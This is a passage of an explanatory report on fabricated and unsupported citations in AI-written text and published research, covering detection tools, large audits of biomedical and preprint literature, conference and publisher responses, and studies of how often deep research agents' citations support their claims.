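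Some bad references pass because most of their details are right. When Stringhini and Blackburn asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a survey, it cited a real 2011 paper, "Detecting malicious web links and identifying their attack types". The title, year and venue were correct, but none of the paper's three real authors were among the seven listed. Naser's rule would give this reference exactly 80 points and confirm it.

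A real identifier can also mislead. Two of the 13 fabricated references in the corrected audit had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted. One cited a 2023 paper on Self-Refine, a method for getting language models to improve their own answers, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Someone who followed the link would find a real paper with almost the same title, so the checker has to compare the title and authors even when the identifier works. A wrong identifier doesn't prove fabrication, either. The same audit found 41 real works cited with faulty identifiers, 30 of which led to a different work.

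### Why most flags can be false

Even a very accurate tool will produce mostly false flags if fabricated references are rare enough. Suppose a tool catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The table compares its results for a large collection of published papers and for a draft that a chatbot wrote from memory.

| | Published papers | Chatbot draft |
|---|---|---|
| References | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
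| Fabricated | 3,000 (0.3%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fabricated and flagged | 2,850 | 190 |
| Fabricated but missed | 150 | 10 |
| Sound but flagged | 9,970 | 8 |
| Precision | 22% | 96% |

The 0.3% is realistic for recent papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites estimates of 0.2% to 0.4% for 2025 papers in three large collections. A 20% fabrication rate is well within the range that studies have found for models writing without search.

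The ratio of true to false flags depends on two things, how common fabrication is and how good the tool is:

true flags / false flags = (fabricated / sound) × (recall / false alarm rate)

This tool's recall divided by its false alarm rate is 95. The chatbot draft has one fabricated reference for every four sound ones, so the tool raises about 24 true flags for each false one. The published papers have 3 fabricated references for every 997 sound ones, so it raises about 3.5 false flags for each true one. Most of its flags are false whenever fewer than about 1% of references are fabricated. To reach 90% precision on the published papers with the same recall, the tool would need a false alarm rate of about 0.03%.

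Authors and publishers should therefore respond to a flag differently. An author checking a chatbot draft can delete every flagged reference and lose only eight sound ones. A publisher who rejected papers because of a flag would mostly be punishing innocent authors. The tool would still save the publisher much work, because a person would have to examine only 12,820 references instead of a million.

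Checking the flagged references with a second tool helps only if that tool makes different mistakes from the first. A technical report that is missing from Crossref may well be missing from Semantic Scholar too, in which case tools that rely on those databases will both flag it. Searching the web or the publisher's own site is a better second check because it doesn't depend on the same records.

### Five tools on the same references

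The 1% false alarm rate in this example is optimistic. Badalova and Mayr checked 104 references from three documents by hand, classed 33 as problematic and 71 as sound, and tested five freely available tools on them. The problems included wrong titles, authors and DOIs, as well as references that nobody could verify. Two of the databases in the table specialise in computing: DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing.

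| Tool | Details compared | Databases | Problems found (of 33) | Problems missed | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Title, authors, journal, year, DOI | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Title | ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| Hallucinator | Title, authors, DOI, arXiv identifier | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, PubMed and others | 29 | 4 | 28 |
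| HalRef | Title, authors, year | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, DBLP | 24 | 9 | 53 |
| RefChecker | Title, authors, year, venue, identifiers | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, DBLP, ACL Anthology, then web search | 32 | 1 | 36 |

RefChecker and CheckIfExist missed almost no problems, but each flagged about half of the correct references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms and missed the most problems, probably in many cases because it compares only titles and so cannot detect false authors or a wrong DOI. HalRef missed more problems and raised more false alarms than Hallucinator. It is designed for PDFs in the format of one family of conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

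The false alarm rates ranged from 28% to 75%. At those rates, if 0.3% of the references in published papers were fabricated, fewer than 1% of any tool's flags would be correct. Even for a draft in which 20% of the references were fabricated, Hallucinator would have the best precision, at about 36%. But the test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document. The tools could do much better on clean reference lists in a standard format. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the failures to PDF extraction, gaps in the databases and query limits.

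Tools disagree partly because they count different things as errors. *Phantom References*, by RefChecker's developers Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), counts a reference as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. It excludes wrong years and venues and small differences in names. Badalova and Mayr, however, counted mismatched venues as problems. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of tools can change depending on whether a real work cited with wrong details counts as a hallucination. Someone comparing tools should first decide whether such references matter for their purpose, then look at the results for each kind of error.

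Manual checks of larger collections also find that most suspicious references are not hallucinated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined published research on computing education and found that most suspicious references were mismatches in the records, valid variants or ordinary citation irregularities. It confirmed 30 as hallucinated.

These tools are usually cheap to run. In one large scan, RefChecker cost about $0.04 per paper, including web searches for references that database lookups left unresolved. HalluCiteChecker runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection, so reviewers can use it on confidential manuscripts that they may not upload. CheckIfExist also returns a corrected reference from the database record, which can help an author fix the reference list.

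### Checking web addresses

Web pages need a different check because bibliographic databases don't list most of them. urlhealth, a tool released by Rao and colleagues, requests each address and gives it one of four labels. If the page loads, the address is live. If the server reports that the page doesn't exist, urlhealth labels the address dead when the Wayback Machine has an old copy and likely hallucinated when it doesn't. Any other result, such as a refusal or a failed connection, leaves the address undecided.

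Rao and colleagues then let three models use urlhealth to correct their own citations. Each model answered the same 435 expert questions with web search and could test its addresses, replace the bad ones and test again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did this while writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it in a separate step afterwards. The table shows the share of addresses that failed with and without the tool, and the share that urlhealth could not classify.

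| Model | Failed without urlhealth | Failed with urlhealth | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low. Rao and colleagues opened 600 undecided addresses from an earlier run in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. Most of the others led to working sites that block automated visitors or charge for access. If the undecided addresses in this experiment were similar, another 1% to 2% of all addresses would be dead. The results for GPT-5.1 are also hard to reconcile with a separate breakdown, which lists 1.8% of its addresses as likely hallucinated. That breakdown may include addresses the model proposed and later replaced.

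A model also has to act on what the tool reports. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still didn't work. Even when a corrected address works, the page may not support the claim.

### Judging a reference without looking it up

Some methods use only a reference's text to judge whether it is hallucinated. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of a reference, such as the length of the title, the number of authors and the age of the paper. Hallucinated references tended to list fewer authors, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. In random pairs of one real and one hallucinated reference, the classifier rated the hallucinated one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. This fell to an average of 83.4% for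 models whose references it had not seen in training, ranging from 67.2% for Kimi K2.5 to 91.6% for GPT-4o mini.

These figures depend on Naser's scoring rule, which supplied the training labels. About 58% of the references labelled as hallucinated were probable matches, and most of those seem to be real, so the classifier may have partly learned to predict which references match their database records poorly. Naser suggests using it to screen out obvious fabrications before any lookup, and estimates that this would save 40% to 60% of the queries. A query takes about a second, so the saving matters mainly for very large collections, where low precision is also the biggest problem.

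Repeating the request works better, at least for lists that a model wrote from memory. Titles named by only one of Naser's ten models had a confirmed match 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles named by two models and 95.6% for those named by three or more. Asking a single model three times also helped: 88.9% of references that appeared at least twice had a confirmed match, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. But this method requires the original prompt, and it will tend to discard real papers that few models name.

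A language model can also judge references from memory. Kim and colleagues tested twelve models on real, altered and invented references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5.0% of the sound ones but missed more than half of the bad ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 70.2% of the sound ones. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Almost all the models had the most trouble with real papers listed under the wrong authors and with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two.

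Using a model's memory to check whether a reference exists works worst for new papers, which may not be in the model's training data. GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% for papers published between 2021 and 2023 to 75.9% for papers from 2024 and 2025. Two Claude models with more recent training data showed no such rise, though they may have memorized the papers in the test. Literature reviews are often meant to cover the newest work, so a checker that relies on a model's memory will tend to flag the references they most need.

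## Fabricated references in published papers and official reports

Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than chatbot drafts do, because authors, reviewers and editors can remove them before publication. But the number in published papers has risen sharply since 2024. Two audits from May 2026 each covered about 2.5 million papers but reached very different rates. In PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, one team found one fabricated reference in about 24,000, and the other estimated one in about 370.

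### Classifying references one by one

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published their audit as a letter in The Lancet. According to Practical Neurology, it covered 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, containing 125,615,773 references. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article in its database.

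CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software checked the papers' references. The software fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. When the details didn't match, filters removed likely false alarms, and the software searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining works. It classed a reference as an error if it found the work under another identifier, and as fabricated if it found no match in any of them.

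The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, only one paper in 2,828 had any. For 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and between 1 January and 18 February 2026 it was one in 277. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. (One paper in 277 is 36 per 10,000, but some papers contain several fabricated references.) Review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers, which is worrying because many readers rely on a review instead of the studies behind it.

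The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably real works. Its recall is unknown. The team had validated the method on 500 records. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, calls the findings serious but objects that the letter leaves out many details of the method.

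### Measuring the excess

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references without deciding whether any particular one was fabricated. The references came from papers on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints) and SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities), and from a 10% random sample of PubMed Central.

They first looked for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references. They then used a language model to remove entries that did not look like academic works, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%. They extracted the titles again, more carefully, which lowered it to 1.54%, and found some of the rest on Google Scholar.

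The remaining unmatched references still include real works that the databases lack. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that share as a baseline and count only the rise above it. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.3% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of references in 2025 were fabricated, but they could not tell which ones.

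| Collection | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Fabricated references, August 2025 | Rise in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.02 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

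Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in these four collections for 2025, assuming the trend held until December. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The SSRN rate may be unreliable, because a count of 767 at a rate of 1.91% implies about 40,000 references, while the SSRN data average nearly 400,000 a month.

The evidence that AI is responsible for the rise is indirect but fairly strong. Fabricated references are more common in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs. Badalova and Mayr point out that neither audit establishes what caused any single fabricated reference, and that Topaz's team also considered paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale.

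Both teams place the start of the steep rise in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. That seems too short to account for 18 months, and it cannot explain the same delay on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fabrication rose sharply when AI tools began to search the literature and write citations themselves, not just polish prose.

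### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The 4,046 fabricated references in the Lancet audit are 0.004% of those checked, averaged over three years. The rate was higher at the end of 2025, at 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is still about 20 times as high.

| | Lancet audit | Zhao and colleagues |
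|---|---|---|
| Papers from PubMed Central | 2.47 million | 374,807 |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
| References covered | Those with a PubMed identifier | All that look like academic works |
| What counts as fabricated | A reference that conflicts with its identifier's record and whose title is in no database | The rise in unmatched titles above the earlier baseline |
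| Estimate | 4,046 in 38 months | 8,140 in August 2025 alone |
| Share of references | 0.004% | 0.27% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the references without a PubMed identifier, which Topaz's team left out. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that these were 23% of the total. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the Lancet audit could include it only if the reference carried another article's identifier. A language model might have made up that identifier, or, as one reader suggests in a comment on Retraction Watch's article, a publisher's software might have linked the reference to the wrong record. Most fabricated references may therefore lack an identifier. If all of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% did, about 1.2% of the references without an identifier would be fabricated, which is quite possible.

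The methods also treat doubtful cases differently. Topaz's team had to be confident that a reference was fabricated before calling it so, and the filters they used to avoid flagging real works may also have missed some fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues don't have to classify individual references, so doubtful cases still contribute to their total.

The excess could also be too high. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would add to it, such as more citations to regional journals or to reports that no database lists. Zhao and colleagues got similar results in several sensitivity tests and consider their estimate a lower bound. One reason is that they accept a title if several papers on Google Scholar have cited it. An invented reference that other authors have copied will pass this test, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that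 exist only as citations.

Neither team counts a reference with a real title but invented authors as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues consider such cases relatively minor, but researchers who looked for them in computing education found that they made up more than half of the confirmed hallucinations.

Independent checks suggest that the higher estimate is closer to the truth. Nature's news team, working with the company Grounded AI, sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025 and confirmed by hand that 65 had at least one invalid reference. That is about 1.6%, and it is a minimum because the team examined only the 100 most suspicious publications. It is seven times the Lancet audit's rate for the same year, but the comparison is rough because Nature's sample came from five large publishers and covered all subjects. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from the sample that more than 110,000 of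 the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 have invalid references. For arXiv, the corrected audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found a rate of 0.14%, which is within a factor of three of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

The Lancet audit is a poor guide to the total number, but it is still good evidence of the trend, and it identifies papers that publishers can act on.

### Many papers with a few each

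Some fabricated references come from worthless papers. CIDRAP describes a 2025 article on a urological operation in which 60% of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fit the narrow topic and was attributed to real urologists. In one surgical journal, the same two core authors appeared on 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references, which suggests a paper mill.

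But these are exceptions. Of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit, 2,564 (91%) had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues also found that papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers with mostly unmatched references hardly did. Spot checks of a few references per paper will therefore miss most of the affected papers. Most likely, authors take a batch of mostly real references from a language model and don't check them all.

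To find out who these authors are, Zhao and colleagues had to work around not knowing which references are fabricated. They gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being fabricated, based on its date, and a probability q = 1 − p of being an ordinary failure to match. In the example with 1.0% and 1.3%, p would be 0.3/1.3, or 23%, in 2025. For references with a match, p and q are both zero. They then fitted the equation

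y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

where y is a trait such as the number of papers the last author had written before 2023. The terms γ and δ allow for differences between fields and dates, α is a constant and ε is random error. The coefficient β shows how far papers with fabricated references differ from comparable papers, after θ has absorbed the effect of ordinary matching failures.

Papers with fabricated references had last authors who had published much less than those on comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv, 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team than in papers by large teams. Less experienced authors know fewer of the papers in their field, so they are less likely to notice an invented title. By 2025, the last authors on papers with fabricated references were publishing as much as the comparison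 group.

Author names in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. When a name did match, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. This fits the tendency of models to recall well-known work best.

### How many get past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, though they do not audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators evidently reject many of these papers for other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation and appeared on the site.

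Journals did no better at catching fabricated references in a second test. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Prestigious journals also offer little protection. Rates were lowest in the top tenth of journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, but showed no clear trend in between.

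Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. Journals can keep out all of a manuscript's fabricated references by rejecting it, but the 85.3% reported by Zhao and colleagues does not count such rejections, because they followed only preprints that reached publication. Their figure shows that journals rarely clean up the reference lists of papers they accept. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, said she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

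### Stricter counts at conferences

Audits of single fields are small enough for people to check every suspicious reference. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) covered all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. From 741,656 references, they selected 4,104, in 2,950 papers, that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv and had no close title match in the databases they searched. They called a reference hallucinated only if nobody could find the work, or if the nearest real paper differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

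Manual checking confirmed 295 papers with at least one hallucinated reference. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true figures are higher, because the search left out references to most other journals and conferences.

Papers with more suspicious references were more likely to contain a hallucinated one. Only 5% of papers with one suspicious reference had a hallucinated reference, compared with 14% of those with two, 41% with three and 61% with four. Every paper with nine or more had at least one hallucinated reference. But about two thirds of the papers with a hallucinated reference had only one or two suspicious references, so checking only papers with three or more would miss most of them.

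*Testing Our Foundations* used a still stricter test in its audit of 5,225 computing education publications since 2021. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if a search failed to find it and it contained demonstrably false details. All 30 hallucinated references were in 14 papers published in 2025 and early 2026, with seven in a single paper. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

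Thirteen of the 30 references were completely invented. The other 17 gave a real title with an author list that was at least partly made up. One had the correct title, conference and DOI of a 2023 paper on AI code generation but attributed it to three prominent researchers who had not written it.

Counts of fabricated references at NeurIPS differ widely. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) reports an analysis that found hallucinated references in at least 53 of the papers accepted in 2025. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports a higher count by Russinovich and colleagues, who found that about one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security had two or more references that were probably fabricated. NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers a year, so one in twenty would mean hundreds. Their count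 also includes real works with substantially wrong author lists, and they relied on automatic checks, which may explain part of the difference.

### Retractions and official reports

Some of the published cases show how fabricated references get into print. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, a Chinese news article, describe a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The authors already had the PubMed identifiers of the papers they wanted to cite. They asked Microsoft Copilot to turn these numbers into formatted references and did not check the output. Most of the dozen or so references it produced do not exist. An ordinary reference manager would have looked up each number in PubMed and copied the record. (PNAS also objected to an AI-generated figure.)

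Experienced academics make the same mistake. In December 2025 a journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong because of invented references, and its senior author gave up a post as associate dean. In May 2026 the editors of a Taylor & Francis education journal published an editorial they had written about academic freedom. The publisher retracted it after they could not explain its fake references (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

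Reports from official bodies have the same problem, often without a journal's reviewers to catch it. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on trends in obesity. Zhao and colleagues mention a prominent US government report on children's health that contained fake citations, which Trump administration officials played down. The researchers expect fabrication to be more common in government reports and company documents than in science, because such documents lack comparable databases and editorial checks. That is plausible, but nobody has audited them on a similar scale.

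When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Some of the fabricated references had already spread to other papers and to systematic reviews. Journals may not correct a paper even after a direct complaint. In November 2025, a pharmacy journal published a paper that cited a nonexistent Nature article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later, according to the site's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

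### What publishers and conferences now do

Editors disagree about whether journals should retract a paper over one fabricated reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue for retraction in a commentary on the Lancet audit, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper and retractions would make others more careful. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings, and retraction when the conclusions depend on them. David Resnik, an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, takes a similar view. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University go further for literature reviews. They argue that because the cited studies are a review's data, inventing a reference can amount to fabricating data and so to research misconduct.

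Citing an invented paper supports retraction even when the citation matters little to the argument, because it shows that the authors cited something they had not read, and a reader cannot know how many of the other references they treated the same way. But automatic retraction would also punish someone whose software garbled a correct reference list. Asking authors to produce every cited source would distinguish the two cases.

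Publishers' rules for unpublished manuscripts vary. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may reject the paper or ask for a revision, depending on how much the errors affect it, and Wiley may ask authors to clarify minor problems. Johnston's journal does not let authors resubmit. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was exploring screening for all its journals. It also said that it does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

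arXiv has one of the harshest penalties. Authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a hallucinated reference, face a one-year suspension. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv, whom 404 Media quotes, said that any later submission must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference. The site's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which this condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added their names without permission or the author list runs to thousands. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

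Conferences have begun to screen every paper. For ICLR 2026, an AI conference, GPTZero checked more than 700,000 citations in submissions and flagged 9,000 for manual review. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, and the organisers rejected those in which they confirmed a hallucinated citation. In its final checks for 2026, ACL rejected more than 100 already accepted papers after senior organisers confirmed that the references did not exist. Their authors had to go through the normal resubmission process. According to *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒*, a post by the writing-software company Paperpal, EMNLP rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors in 2026.

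EACL 2027, another language-processing conference, will use GPTZero's software to check every reference list, and the organisers will examine what it flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and may also bar all the paper's authors from the 2027 and 2028 conferences. "Unverifiable" is broader than "fabricated" and could include a real technical report that no database lists, so the outcome depends heavily on how carefully the organisers check. Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties, partly because authors may copy a fabricated entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI.

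### The easy part of the problem

Hosseini calls the Lancet audit "low-hanging fruit". He considers AI citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, but not wholly invented, a bigger problem, and told Retraction Watch that researchers are far from being able to detect them. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe invented titles as the most detectable form of the problem. They think it is more common, and harder to detect, for a real source to be cited for a claim it does not make.

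Baethge and Jergas's older estimate for major quotation errors in medical papers is 8%, about 30 times Zhao and colleagues' estimate for fabricated references in PubMed Central. The two rates have slightly different denominators. In a paper with 100 citations, a reader should expect about eight serious misattributions and probably no fabricated references.

Fabricated references are also the easiest kind of faulty reference for authors to remove. Anyone threatened with a ban can run a reference list through a checker and replace whatever it cannot find, without reading any of the sources. The rejections and retractions in 2026 suggest that the problem persists, although Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline that November suggesting that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Even if fabricated references did disappear, the remaining citations could be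 as inaccurate as before.

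## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

After finding the cited work, the checker tests whether it supports the claim. In recent tests of deep research agents, roughly 40% to 80% of citations passed this check. The pass rate depends heavily on how the researchers matched citations to sentences, how much of each source the judge could see, and how strict the judge was.

### From a sentence to a verdict

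The first step is to split the text into claims. Software can split it at the end of each sentence, which is fast and gives the same result every time. But a sentence may contain several claims, some right and others wrong.

The checker then decides which sentences each citation covers, since writers often put a single citation at the end of a passage. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) attaches that citation to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation of their own. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. Suppose a passage has three claims, each in its own sentence, and one citation at the end, and the source supports only the last claim. The first rule gives three claim-source pairs, of which one is supported, while the second gives one supported pair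 and two uncited claims.

Next, the checker fetches the work that the reference names, which may not be the one its identifier opens. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews using web search. The reviews contained 8,050 references, and there were problems with 11.5% of those from GPT-5.5 and about 29% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77% of the problem cases, a valid PubMed identifier led to a different article. A checker who reads that article will probably find no support for the claim, even if the paper named in the reference contains it.

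The checker also has to find the relevant passage, which may be a single line in a long paper. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) cut each source into overlapping 1,400-character pieces, ranked them by the words they shared with the claim, and showed the judge the top five. The judge has less to read this way but may never see a passage that makes the same point in other words. Reading only the start of the text is worse. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this inflated the measured share of unsupported citations severalfold.

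The last step is to judge whether the claim is fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted. The imaginary review of tesmoline, the drug for leg cramps, cites Okafor (2019) for the claim that the drug is safe in patients with kidney disease. Suppose the abstract reports few side effects in 180 adults over 60. A search of the full text for "kidney" finds two passages. In the methods, Okafor excludes people with kidney disease from the study. In the discussion, Okafor recommends a separate trial in these patients. The paper covers the right drug and outcome but has no data on patients with kidney disease, so the claim is unsupported.

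The verdict is therefore "unsupported". It is not "contradicted", because Okafor did not find the drug unsafe in kidney disease. Other claims citing the same paper would get different verdicts.

| Claim citing Okafor (2019) | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesmoline had few side effects in adults over 60 without kidney disease | Fully supported | The drug, population and outcome all match |
| Tesmoline had few side effects in adults over 60, with or without kidney disease | Partly supported | The study covers only those without it |
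| Tesmoline is safe in patients with kidney disease | Unsupported | Okafor excluded these patients |
| Tesmoline prevents falls in adults over 60 | Unsupported | Okafor did not measure falls |
| Tesmoline had no side effects in adults over 60 | Contradicted | Okafor reports a few |

A hasty checker could pass the kidney claim, because the paper mentions the drug, its safety and kidney disease. It helps to write down the population, treatment and outcome in both the claim and the study, then compare them.

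### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC ran most of this procedure automatically on reports from 14 models. Each model worked as a deep research agent with web search, answering questions from a set of 130. Software extracted the claim-source pairs and tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged separately whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

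| Model | Questions answered with valid citations | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
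| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

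More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 frontier models (all except the open models Pixtral, Llama and OSS-120B), more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of claims had support. Opening a few links and finding pages on the right subject therefore tells a reader little about whether the claims are accurate. For GPT-5.4, almost every link worked and 93.7% of pages were on topic, but the judge found support for fewer than half of the claims.

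Some newer models did worse than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more make more mistakes, since GPT-5 Mini produced the most cited passages and had the lowest support rate of the frontier models. But these models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence. Each model may also have answered only 30 questions, since all the percentages in the second column are multiples of one thirtieth (83.3% is 25 of 30).

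### Does more searching make citations worse?

A second experiment is better evidence on this question because it compares each model with itself. Onweller and colleagues tested two models under seven different limits on the number of tool calls, which are the requests an agent makes to search the web or open a page.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
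|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The support rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues report an average fall of about 42%, but this is 42.0 percentage points, the average of 61.9 and 22.1. In relative terms, the rate fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and pages that were on topic stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues infer that the agents still found suitable pages but got worse at keeping facts from many pages apart.

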